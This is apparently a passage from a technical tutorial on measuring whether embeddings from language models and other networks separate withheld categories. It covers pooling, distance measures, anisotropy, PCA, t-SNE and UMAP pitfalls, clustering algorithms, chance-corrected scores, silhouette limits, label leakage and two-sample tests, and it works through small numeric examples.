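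Different measures can favor different layers. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-1B, a classifier of sentence types did best at the input layer, while the Euclidean distance between the types was largest at layer 25. Distances can grow from layer to layer just because all the vectors get longer, so comparing layers requires dividing the distance between categories by the spread within them.

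It is safest to report the results for every layer. Some layers will score well by luck, so reporting only the best one biases the result upwards.

### One vector from many tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An item that spans several tokens, such as a sentence, needs a rule for turning their hidden states into one vector. In most generative models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last reflects the whole text. But *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out that training prepares this state to predict the next token, not to summarise a sentence. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the states h₁, …, h_T of all T tokens:

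h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T.

For clustering with an unmodified model, mean pooling is usually the better choice. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues, 2025) compared pooling rules on 21 English clustering data sets. With Llama-3.2-1B, mean pooling scored 45.8%, the last token 33.2%, and a special end marker added to the text 23.4%. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that the last token also does worse as texts get longer.

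A prompt can close the gap between the last token's embedding and mean pooling. When Roth and colleagues wrapped each text in the words "This sentence … belongs to the following cluster", the last token's score in Llama rose to 46.8%, while mean pooling stayed at about 45%. In the small Qwen3-0.6B, the same prompt raised the last token's score by less than two points. But even if the prompt doesn't name the withheld categories, the test then measures how the model arranges texts when asked to sort them, rather than how it arranges them unprompted.

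The last token can instead outperform mean pooling if training has taught the model to summarize the input there. *M3DR* (2025) reports retrieval scores of 49.3 for the last token and 35.9 for mean pooling in a system trained to retrieve documents. Linear methods that use labels seem less sensitive to the choice of pooling method. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), mean pooling improved sentiment detection in three models only slightly, and the difference was not significant.

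Mean pooling should normally leave out the first token. In GPT-2 and LLaMa, its hidden state has such a large norm compared with the others that it can hide the structure among them, so *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) often omits it.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Write ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + x_d²) for the length of a vector and x · y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d for the dot product. The Euclidean distance d(x, y) is then ‖x − y‖. The usual alternative is the cosine distance,

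c(x, y) = 1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖‖y‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance ignores length, which is an advantage if length reflects something irrelevant, such as how common a word is, but a drawback if the categories' embeddings differ in length. The eight items from the first section are an extreme case because their embeddings are single numbers. All positive numbers point the same way, so the cosine distance between the A item at 1 and the B item at 9 is 0.

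Dividing each vector by its own length produces unit-length vectors, and on these the two distances agree. Expanding the square gives

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x · y = 2 − 2x · y = 2c(x, y).

When embeddings are scaled to unit length, squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Both rank pairs of items in the same order, so they give the same nearest neighbours. The investigator mainly has to choose whether to keep the original lengths, and can report both versions if there is no reason to expect length to matter.

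### Crowded directions and dominating coordinates

Cosine similarities between language-model embeddings are often high even for unrelated texts, because the vectors lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy. A similarity of 0.9 therefore means little unless the investigator knows the average for random pairs, which varies widely between models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine similarity between random pairs of hidden states in 21 models and found values between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers that mattered for their analysis. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports 0.9999 for Mamba-130M. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the final hidden states of different prompts averaged only about 0.2 in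 a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 in Pythia.

One cause is a coordinate that is huge in every vector. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while those in Llama-3-8B reached only 30 to 40.

A single large coordinate can dominate a comparison even when it is unrelated to what is being compared. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) computed the average difference between the hidden states of negated and affirmative sentences for each of four languages. In Gemma-3-4B, the four vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96. One coordinate accounted for 86 to 93% of their squared length, and setting it to zero lowered the similarity to 0.64. The vectors controlled negation in the model's translations almost as well without that coordinate. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, removing the largest coordinate raised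 the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64, and in the Qwen and Llama models it changed almost nothing.

Four items show how this can hide a category, and what helps. Let the first coordinate be 100 for all of them and the other two depend on the category:

A₁ = (100, 2, 1), A₂ = (100, 1, 2), B₁ = (100, −2, −1), B₂ = (100, −1, −2).

All cosine similarities are now at least 0.999. Centring the embeddings by subtracting their average vector, here (100, 0, 0), restores the differences between these similarities. It doesn't change Euclidean distances, because it shifts every item by the same vector.

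Centring is not enough if the large coordinate also varies. Suppose it is 95 for A₁ and B₁ but 105 for A₂ and B₂. A₁ is then closer to B₁ than to A₂, with or without centring. Standardising, which centres each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation, restores the categories:

| First coordinate | Treatment | Cosine similarity, A₁ and A₂ | Cosine similarity, A₁ and B₁ | Euclidean distance, A₁ and A₂ | Euclidean distance, A₁ and B₁ |
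|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | None | 0.9999 | 0.9990 | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| Always 100 | Centred | 0.80 | −1.00 | 1.41 | 4.47 |
| 95 or 105 | Centred | −0.70 | 0.67 | 10.10 | 4.47 |
| 95 or 105 | Standardised | 0.20 | −0.33 | 2.19 | 2.83 |

Houghton and colleagues standardised their hidden states for this reason and also published the raw results. For Pythia 1.4B, standardising reduced the overlap between the directions for words and for word classes from 0.023 to 0.006. For the other family of models they studied, the raw and standardised results were nearly the same.

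Standardising gives a coordinate that contains only faint noise as much weight as any other, and it weakens a large coordinate that happens to carry the category. Centring is milder, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) applies it before every cosine comparison. The aim should not be to spread the vectors evenly in all directions, because a perfectly even spread is not always compatible with clusters (*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, 2026).

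### Full or reduced dimension

Another weakness of distances is that they become nearly equal when there are many coordinates. Suppose an embedding has d coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The squared distance between two items of the same category averages 2d, and the distance has a standard deviation of about 1/√(2d) of its mean, which is 10% for 50 coordinates and 1% for 5,000.

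If the averages of two categories differ by 4 on one of the 5,000 coordinates, that coordinate alone is enough to sort about 98% of the items. But the typical squared distance is 10,000 within a category and 10,016 between categories, so the typical distance rises only from 100 to 100.08. This difference is much smaller than the random variation in distance, which is about 1. The problem is usually less severe in real embeddings because their coordinates are correlated, which leaves fewer independent directions for noise.

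Principal component analysis (PCA) removes noise by keeping only the directions along which the embeddings vary most, but it can also remove the category. Holmström and colleagues gave 21 models sentences in ten languages and kept enough components to retain 98% of the variance. In several multilingual models, including Qwen3-8B, two components were enough to do this at some layers. A probe for the language of the text did no better than chance on the components PCA kept, but reached 96 to 99% accuracy on those it discarded.

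The main analysis should therefore use all the dimensions, with PCA as a check. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average cosine similarity of random pairs and the number of components needed for 98% of the variance. Embeddings can have a high average similarity and still need many components. OPT-6.7B had an average similarity of 0.99, like Qwen3-8B, but needed 3,477 components.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP pictures are not evidence

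Most published pictures of embeddings come from t-SNE or UMAP, two methods that place items on a plane so that near neighbours stay together. Both discard much of the information about how far apart the items were.

For each item i, t-SNE turns the distances d_ij to the other items into neighbour probabilities:

p(j given i) = exp(−d_ij²/2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/2σ_i²).

The method chooses σ_i separately for each item so that every item has about the same effective number of neighbours. As a result, a dense group and a sparse one can look equally compact. The method then moves points around the plane until the probabilities computed from their positions match those computed from the embeddings as closely as possible.

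Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose items are 1 apart within a group and 3 apart between groups. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.44. Items in different groups were three times as far apart as items in the same group and are now only 4% further apart, but t-SNE computes the same similarities. High-dimensional noise has nearly this effect, since it adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

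Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a plot with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with arbitrarily weak ones. They also built an imitation of a well-known set of 2,638 cells that had much weaker clusters but produced an almost indistinguishable plot. The imitation kept the order of every item's neighbours, so its plot exaggerated existing groups rather than inventing them. Data in which all distances are nearly equal are more worrying, because changing the squared distances between 200 equally distant points by about 1% was enough to produce strikingly different plots.

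t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE separated. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the plot no longer showed the separation. They also proved that t-SNE cannot place one point far from all the others, however extreme an outlier it is.

UMAP starts from each item's nearest neighbours and weights a neighbour at distance d by exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where ρ is the distance to the nearest one and σ again varies by item. Because UMAP subtracts ρ, adding a constant to every distance leaves the weights unchanged, so UMAP also fails to show how weak the separation is. *EmbedOR* (Saidi, Hickok and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as prone to splitting continuous regions and missing real clusters. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of published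 work, warns against reading the gaps between plotted groups as distances in the original space. Plotting the first two principal components instead is not a safe alternative, since separate clusters can overlap in the plot.

t-SNE provably shows sufficiently round and well-separated clusters as separate groups, but separate groups in a t-SNE plot do not imply that the data has clusters.

The remedy is to measure the grouping in the original space. The investigator can print the full matrix of distances with the items sorted by category, which makes the gap between 10.05 and 10.44 visible. The investigator can also calculate the share of each item's nearest neighbours that belong to its category, and the silhouette, which compares an item's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. Silhouettes, distance matrices and clustering trees all distinguished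 the real cells from the counterfeit ones. Clustering also works in the full space. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) ran a version of k-means directly on unit-length embeddings with 3,072 dimensions. A t-SNE or UMAP plot can then illustrate the result, with points coloured by the clusters found in the original space.

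## Clustering the embeddings and scoring the match with the categories

After choosing the embeddings and a distance measure, the investigator clusters the items and scores how well the clusters match the categories. The category labels should affect only the score, but they can easily influence the clustering too.

### Three clustering algorithms

K-means divides the items into k groups, where the investigator chooses k. The algorithm starts with k points as provisional centres. It assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until no item changes group. No step can increase the total squared distance between items and their centres,

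W = Σ_c Σ_(i in c) ‖x_i − m_c‖²,

where m_c is the average of cluster c. For the eight items of the first section and k = 2, the result is {0, 1, 2} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}. The averages are 1 and 7, and W = 2 + 10 = 12. The A item at 6 ends up with the B items.

K-means works best when the clusters are compact, roughly round and similar in width. It tends to cut long clusters in half, as with the strip of houses in the first section.

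The result can also depend on the starting centres. With k = 3 and starting centres at 0, 1 and 2, the algorithm stops at {0}, {1, 2} and {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, where W = 10.5. Other starting centres can lead to {0, 1, 2}, {5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, where W = 4.5. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest W, which requires no labels. But {0, 1, 2}, {5, 6, 7} and {8, 9} also has W = 4.5, so the best result is not always unique.

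Agglomerative clustering is the kind of hierarchical clustering that Elman used. It starts with single items and merges two clusters at a time. With Ward linkage, it always chooses the merger that increases W the least. Merging clusters a and b, which have n_a and n_b items, increases W by

[n_a·n_b / (n_a + n_b)] · ‖m_a − m_b‖².

For the eight items, each of the first five mergers raises the total squared distance between items and their cluster means by 0.5 or 1.5. The next merger completes the group {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} and raises the total by 7.5, and the last joins everything and raises it by 67.5. The jump at the last merger suggests stopping at two clusters, which are the same two that k-means found. Like k-means, Ward linkage favours compact, round clusters because it tries to keep this total small. It needs no random start, but it can't undo a poor early merger.

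HDBSCAN looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. The documentation of the hdbscan software library describes five steps:

1. Find each item's core distance, which is the distance to its r-th nearest neighbour. The distance between two items then becomes the largest of their two core distances and their original distance. This pushes isolated items further away from everything else.
2. Connect all the items in a tree that uses the shortest possible links.
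3. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree breaks into smaller and smaller pieces.
4. Count a break as a real split only if both pieces have at least a chosen minimum number of items. Otherwise, the larger piece continues as the same cluster and the other items drop out of it.
5. Calculate each cluster's stability, Σ(λ_p − λ_birth), where λ is 1 divided by distance, λ_birth is its value when the cluster first appears and λ_p its value when item p leaves. Keep a cluster whole if its stability exceeds the combined stability of the clusters it splits into.

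Items outside every chosen cluster count as noise.

With r = 2 and a minimum size of 3, the eight items split at the gap between 2 and 5, where the distance is 3. The lower group breaks up at a distance of 2, so its stability is 3 × (1/2 − 1/3) = 0.5. In the upper group, the items at 5 and 9 drop out at a distance of 2, but the other three stay connected down to a distance of 1. Its stability is 2 × (1/2 − 1/3) + 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 2.33. The two groups total 2.83, while a single cluster of all eight items has a stability of 8 × 1/3 = 2.67, so HDBSCAN keeps the two groups. With a minimum size of 4, the lower group would be too small to count, so HDBSCAN would find no separate groups.

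HDBSCAN can find clusters of any shape, but it can also label items as noise, which complicates the scoring. Suppose it returned the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {7, 8, 9} and labeled the items at 5 and 6 as noise. Ignoring the noise would make the match with the categories perfect, because the two difficult items wouldn't count. It is safer to treat the noise as one more cluster and report how many items it contains.

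In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) followed this convention when comparing clustering algorithms on 26 image collections. Agglomerative clustering with the correct number of clusters ranked best by a small margin. HDBSCAN ranked worst, which they attribute to its noise class.

They also found that most of the algorithms worked better on embeddings from trained networks after UMAP had reduced them to between 5 and 200 dimensions. But UMAP doesn't always help. In *CIM-Embed*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) used HDBSCAN to cluster embeddings of products from an online shop. When the aim was to sort 5,373 products into 50 types, UMAP lowered one model's score from 89 to 75 out of 100 and raised the number of clusters from 52 to 328. They did not readjust HDBSCAN's settings after applying UMAP, which may explain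 part of the drop. An investigator who uses UMAP before clustering should therefore also report the result without it.

### Purity, the Rand index and their corrected versions

Every score in this group starts from a table that counts how many items of each category fall into each cluster. For the k-means result with k = 2, the table is:

| Cluster | Category A | Category B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
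| {0, 1, 2} | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Let n_ij be the number of items in cluster i and category j, R_i the size of cluster i, C_j the size of category j, and N the number of items.

Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common category in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j n_ij = (3 + 4)/8 = 0.875.

The Rand index (RI) is the share of item pairs on which the clusters and the categories agree, meaning the two items are together in both groupings or apart in both. Eight items make 28 pairs. Nine pairs are together in both groupings and 12 are apart in both, so the RI is 21/28 = 0.75.

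The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI]).

E[RI] is the average Rand index over all ways of shuffling the labels with the cluster and category sizes fixed. It is 0.505 here, so ARI = (0.75 − 0.505)/(1 − 0.505) = 0.49. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings, averages 0 for shuffled labels, and is negative when the agreement is worse than chance.

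Adjusted mutual information (AMI) makes the same correction to a different quantity. Mutual information measures how much knowing an item's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its category:

MI = Σ_ij (n_ij/N) · ln[N·n_ij / (R_i·C_j)],

where empty cells count as 0. The uncertainty in the clustering itself is its entropy, H(U) = −Σ_i (R_i/N) ln(R_i/N), and H(V) is the same quantity for the categories. The version that Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, use is

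AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E[MI]).

In the example, MI = 0.380, H(U) = 0.662 and H(V) = 0.693. E[MI] depends on how many A items fall in the cluster of three when the labels are assigned at random. There is a 1/7 chance that the cluster has either no A items or three, which gives an MI of 0.380. Otherwise it has one or two, which gives an MI of 0.034. E[MI] is therefore 0.083, and AMI = (0.380 − 0.083)/(0.677 − 0.083) = 0.50. Leaving out both E[MI] terms gives normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0.56.

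### Why uncorrected scores look too good

Purity, the Rand index and NMI all suggest a better match than ARI and AMI do. The next table compares the k-means result with its average score under shuffled labels, and with two clusterings that contain no information about the categories:

| Clustering | Purity | Rand index | NMI | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
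| Same clusters, labels shuffled (average) | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| All items in one cluster | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every item in its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The purity of 0.875 could easily be luck, since ten of the 70 possible labellings reach it and purity can't fall below 0.625 with these cluster sizes. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 1 when every item has its own cluster. NMI has a similar weakness. It is 0.50 for the useless clustering in the last row, almost as high as for the k-means result.

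The same thing happens with real embeddings. Xu and colleagues clustered 14,997 combinations of a product and an instruction, such as to group by colour or material. They scored each of 449 grouping tasks separately and averaged the results. A general-purpose model, Gemini Embedding 2, had an average V-measure of 59%, which corresponds to an NMI of 0.59, but an ARI of only 0.04. HDBSCAN had produced about 3,800 clusters for 2,123 true groups, and most of the apparent agreement came from splitting the groups into many small clusters.

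Romano and colleagues also showed that NMI has no fixed value for unrelated groupings. For random groupings of 100 objects, it changes with the number of groups. Comparing clusterings by NMI will therefore tend to favour the one with more clusters.

The correction for chance depends on what counts as a random clustering. *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017) describes the usual model, which is equivalent to randomly permuting the labels. *Resampled Mutual Information for Clustering and Community Detection* (2024) criticises adjusted scores because they depend on assuming a random model. Assuming permuted labels is reasonable when the category was withheld from the network, since the question is whether these particular clusters are related to the labels.

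### Categories of unequal size

The ARI can be high even when a clustering fails to separate small categories, because it counts pairs. Suppose category A has 90 items and B and C have 5 each, and a clustering separates A perfectly but puts B and C together. Of the 4,025 pairs of items that share a category, 4,005 are pairs of A items, so the ARI is 0.98. The AMI is lower but still high, at 0.90. The failure becomes obvious only when the investigator scores the ten B and C items on their own, which gives an ARI and AMI of 0.

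Romano and colleagues recommend the ARI when the categories are large and equal in size, and the AMI when sizes are unequal and some categories are small. Lowe and colleagues chose the AMI because half of their image collections were unbalanced. In one collection of insect photographs, the most common species had 782 times as many images as the rarest.

The AMI can also be too insensitive. *Enhanced Spatial Clustering of Single-Molecule Localizations with Graph Neural Networks* (2024) compares two methods for finding small clusters of molecules against a large background. The AMI was 0.70 for the better method and 0.67 for the worse one. The difference was much clearer with a version of the ARI that gives every cluster equal weight, which was 0.67 for the better method and 0.47 for the worse one. When categories are very unequal in size, it is best to report a result for each category alongside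 the overall score.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The simplest choice is to set the number of clusters to the number of categories. This uses how many categories there are, but not which items belong to them. The question is then whether the groups match the categories when the embeddings are split into that many groups.

Setting k to the number of categories can give a low score when a category has strong subgroups. Suppose category A has ten items near 0 and ten near 20, while category B has ten items near 24. K-means with k = 2 separates the items near 0 from all the others, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is only 0.07. With k = 3, every cluster contains a single category and the ARI rises to 0.55. It remains below 1 because A is split between two clusters.

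Using more clusters than categories, or overclustering, can reveal that a category consists of several groups. Purity is a natural measure for this, because splitting a category doesn't lower it. But the investigator has to compare it with the purity of the same clusters under shuffled labels, since small clusters are often pure by chance.

A sweep runs the clustering for many values of k, as Iyer and colleagues did with the emotion embeddings. As with layers, the investigator should report every result, not just the best. A match that appears at only one value of k is less convincing than one that holds across a range of values.

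The number of clusters can also come from the embeddings alone. With Ward's method, a sharp jump in the within-cluster sum of squares suggests where to stop merging. HDBSCAN determines the number once the minimum cluster size is set. Another option is to choose the number with the highest average silhouette score.

### The silhouette and its limits

The silhouette measures how well each item fits its group. For item i, let a_i be the average distance to the other members of its own group, and b_i the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

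s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i).

Values near 1 mean the item is much closer to its own group than to any other, values near 0 mean it lies between groups, and negative values mean it is closer to another group.

An investigator can calculate the silhouette for clusters or for the categories themselves. For the A item at 6, the average distance to the other A items is (6 + 5 + 4)/3 = 5, and the average distance to the B items is (1 + 1 + 2 + 3)/4 = 1.75. Its silhouette is (1.75 − 5)/5 = −0.65, which correctly identifies it as the misplaced item. All eight values are:

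| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A | A | A | B | A | B | B | B |
| Silhouette | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.08 | −0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The mean is 0.40. The mean for the two k-means clusters is 0.69, and for the best division into three clusters it is about 0.56, so someone choosing between two and three clusters would choose two without needing the labels.

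The silhouette favours compact, round groups. In the first section's ring example, suppose the A items are together at the centre and the B items are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. The average distance between two points on the circle is 4/π = 1.27, while the distance from the circle to the centre is 1. Every B item therefore has a silhouette of (1 − 1.27)/1.27 = −0.21, as if it belonged with A, even though empty space separates the two categories.

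This preference matters in single-cell biology, where researchers use embeddings to combine measurements of cells from different laboratories. A good embedding removes batch effects, which are technical differences between samples, but keeps different cell types apart. Many studies have used the silhouette to judge whether an embedding does both.

Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, argue that the silhouette score is unreliable for benchmarking single-cell integration. The score was designed to compare different clusterings of a single embedding. In integration benchmarks, researchers replace the algorithm's clusters with known labels and compare the scores of different embeddings. Labelled groups can have irregular shapes that no clustering algorithm would produce. One embedding can also score higher than another because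 its groups are rounder, without representing the biology any better.

Their tests on real data support this. In a set of 24,704 bone marrow cells, the silhouette of the cell types was almost the same without batch correction as with a weak one. In a lung atlas of 584,944 cells, it was nearly the same for a naive correction as for a good one. It did rank the embeddings as expected in a breast atlas, where the cell types were well separated and batch effects were small. The ARI and NMI ranked the embeddings as expected in all these data sets.

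The silhouette can also miss batch effects, because b_i depends only on the nearest other group. If four batches form two overlapping pairs, every silhouette can be close to 0 while the pairs remain far apart. Researchers nevertheless treat a silhouette near 0 as a sign that batches are well mixed, and Rautenstrauch and Ohler found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that had used it this way.

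Readers should also check which scale a paper uses, because many single-cell studies report (s + 1)/2 instead of s. On that scale, 0.5 means that the groups overlap completely.

Lowe and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that the silhouette was strongly correlated with the AMI across their image collections, especially when they calculated the silhouette after UMAP. The two findings are compatible because Lowe and colleagues scored clusters found by an algorithm rather than groups defined by labels. The silhouette is useful for choosing among clusterings when no labels are available, but it is much weaker evidence that one network reflects a category better than another does.

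High scores can also be misleading because well-separated groups can match cell types and still misrepresent how those types relate to one another. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) trained a small network called Islander that beat all the leading methods on standard measures for cell embeddings but distorted the biological structure of the data.

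### Measures that need no clustering

Neighbour measures don't require choosing a clustering algorithm. The simplest is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that belong to its own category, averaged over all items. In the eight-item example with k = 2, the items at 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 have two neighbours of their own category. The items at 5 and 7 have one each, and the item at 6 has none. The average share is therefore 12/16 = 0.75.

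If the labels were unrelated to the embeddings, the expected share would be 3/7 = 0.43, because three of the seven other items belong to the same category. In general, it is

Σ_c (n_c/N) · (n_c − 1)/(N − 1),

where n_c is the size of category c. For the categories of 90, 5 and 5 items, this is already 0.81, so a share of 0.81 would mean nothing.

Categorical modularity adjusts for category sizes. Casacuberta, Halevy and Blasi (2021), in *Evaluating Word Embeddings with Categorical Modularity*, link each word to its k nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Let e_c be the share of all links that connect two words of category c, and a_c the share of links that start from words of category c. The modularity is

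Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²), with a normalised version Q_norm = Q / (1 − Σ_c a_c²).

In the eight-item example, e_A = e_B = 6/16 and a_A = a_B = 1/2, so Q = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 and Q_norm = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The maximum Q_norm is 1. For labels unrelated to the embeddings, the average Q_norm is close to 0 in large data sets but slightly negative in small ones, because an item can't be its own neighbour. In this example, the average would be −0.14.

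Casacuberta and colleagues applied the measure to 500 words in 29 languages, with three sets of word embeddings for each language. The words belonged to 59 categories at three levels of detail. For example, "chair" was a concrete object, an artefact and a piece of furniture. They used only two to four neighbours because some categories had as few as four words, and using more neighbours would have forced links to other categories.

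Embeddings with higher modularity also tended to do better on practical tasks. The rank correlation between modularity and performance was 0.71 for judging word similarity and 0.54 for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. For the reviews, the correlation was only 0.09 when modularity was calculated from groups that an algorithm found in the same graph. The categories therefore added information that the strength of the natural clusters did not provide. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the number of neighbours and the level of detail that gave the best result for each task.

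Neighbour measures can detect categories that have no gaps around them, such as the northern and southern houses in the first section. But because these measures are local, a category split into many small groups across the space can score as well as one that forms a single region. A high neighbour share therefore does not show that the category is a cluster.

### How labels leak into the score

A clustering is unsupervised only if the labels play no part in producing it. An investigator who tries several settings and keeps the one that best matches the categories is using the labels indirectly. For example, the two k-means results with W = 4.5 have ARIs of 0.46 and 0.31, and the embeddings give no reason to prefer either result. An investigator who reports 0.46 because it is higher has used the labels to choose the clustering.

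Xu and colleagues are unusually open about this problem. They used the evaluation labels to select HDBSCAN's settings for their main results, then measured how much difference it made. Their own model scored as follows with three ways of choosing the settings:

| Choice of settings | V-measure, % |
|---|---|
| The same fixed settings for every model | 90.22 |
| Best of 12 settings, chosen with the labels of all tasks | 95.22 |
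| Best of 12 settings, chosen on 40 product types and scored on the other ten | 95.15 |

Using the labels to choose the settings added five points. Almost all of the gain remained when the settings came from different product types, so little of it came from fitting the categories under test. The labelled tasks probably showed how large the groups usually were, and this information from the labels helped with other tasks of similar size. The result supports the claim that the embeddings match new categories once labelled examples have set the level of detail, but not that HDBSCAN would find those categories without labels.

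Label-based tuning also widened the lead of the researchers' own model, although that lead was large without it. Two general-purpose models scored 50.89 and 53.06 under all three rules, because no other setting improved on the fixed one. In separate tests on other image collections, including Clevr-4, Xu and colleagues used the same labels to choose among 48 settings and to calculate the score. They acknowledge that this makes the results optimistic, but they give no scores for fixed settings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

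Leakage can come from training as well as from tuning. Xu and colleagues trained their model on labelled groups of other products, so their results would not be a test of withheld categories even with fixed settings.

Single-cell biologists commonly use the labels to choose clustering settings. They often run the Leiden algorithm, which clusters a graph of neighbouring cells, at many resolutions and report the highest ARI or NMI. Rautenstrauch and Ohler did this too, and they examined the consequences in the supplementary information to an earlier version of their paper. For one embedding of cells from 22 types, the highest scores came from a clustering with 12 groups. When they allowed only clusterings whose number of groups was within 20% of the true number, the ranking of the embeddings changed in several cases.

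In a cleaner procedure, Lowe and colleagues chose all clustering settings on ImageNet, the data their networks had been trained on, and then applied them unchanged to the other 25 image collections. Where no such data exist, the investigator can fix the settings in advance or choose them by a measure that ignores the labels, such as W for repeated k-means runs or the silhouette of the clusters. If the labels have to guide the choice, a permutation test must repeat the entire search for every shuffle, so that the shuffled labels get the same advantage as the true ones.

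## Testing whether categories have different distributions

A two-sample test can detect a difference between two categories even when they form no clusters, as with the northern and southern houses in the first section. Its null hypothesis is that both sets of embeddings come from the same distribution. Four common tests differ in how they compare the sets.

### Energy distance

Energy distance compares the distances between two categories with the distances inside them. Let X and X′ be two independent random items from category A, and Y and Y′ two from category B. With E for the average,

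D = 2E[d(X, Y)] − E[d(X, X′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)].

If both categories have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and D is 0. With Euclidean distance, D is above 0 whenever the distributions differ, provided the average distances are finite. The difference can be in position, spread or shape.

In the eight-item example, category A is at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and category B at 5, 7, 8 and 9. The 16 distances between A and B add up to 82, so their average is 5.125. The usual estimate of the averages within a category counts every ordered pair, including each item paired with itself at distance 0. The six distances among the A items add up to 19, which gives 2 × 19/16 = 2.375. Those among the B items add up to 13, which gives 1.625. So

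D = 2 × 5.125 − 2.375 − 1.625 = 6.25.

Energy distance also detects the difference between the categories in the ring example, where the silhouette was misleading. The average distance is 1 between the categories, 0 among the A items at the centre and 1.27 among the B items on the circle. D is therefore 2 × 1 − 0 − 1.27 = 0.73, even though both categories have the same average position.

The differences that energy distance can detect depend on the distance measure used. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) includes code that calculates energy distances between sets of text embeddings, with cosine distance as the default. For vectors of unit length, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, and with squared distances, energy distance depends only on the gap between the two sets' averages. The cosine version can therefore detect only a difference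 in average direction. Scaling the embeddings to unit length and using ordinary Euclidean distance avoids this limitation.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses similarities instead of distances. A function called a kernel, k(x, y), gives the similarity of two items, and

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ν²),

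where the bandwidth ν sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In principle, MMD with this kernel can detect any difference between two distributions. In practice, a poor bandwidth can hide the difference, as the eight items show:

| Bandwidth ν | MMD² | What the score responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | Nothing, because each item resembles only itself and every equal split scores 0.50 |
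| 4 | 0.72 | Differences on the scale of the typical distance |
| 100 | 0.0025 | Almost only the gap between the two averages, since MMD² ≈ (7.25 − 2.25)²/ν² |

The relevant comparison is between the scores for the true labels and for shuffled labels at the same bandwidth. Values in different rows are not comparable.

The median heuristic, the usual default, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between all pairs of items, which is 4 here. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) describes this as a reasonable choice. But a single bandwidth can fail when the categories differ in fine detail. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two distributions that each have nine clumps, in the same places. The clumps are round in one distribution and stretched in various directions in the other. A Gaussian kernel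 treats all directions alike, so a test that uses one needs many items to tell the two distributions apart.

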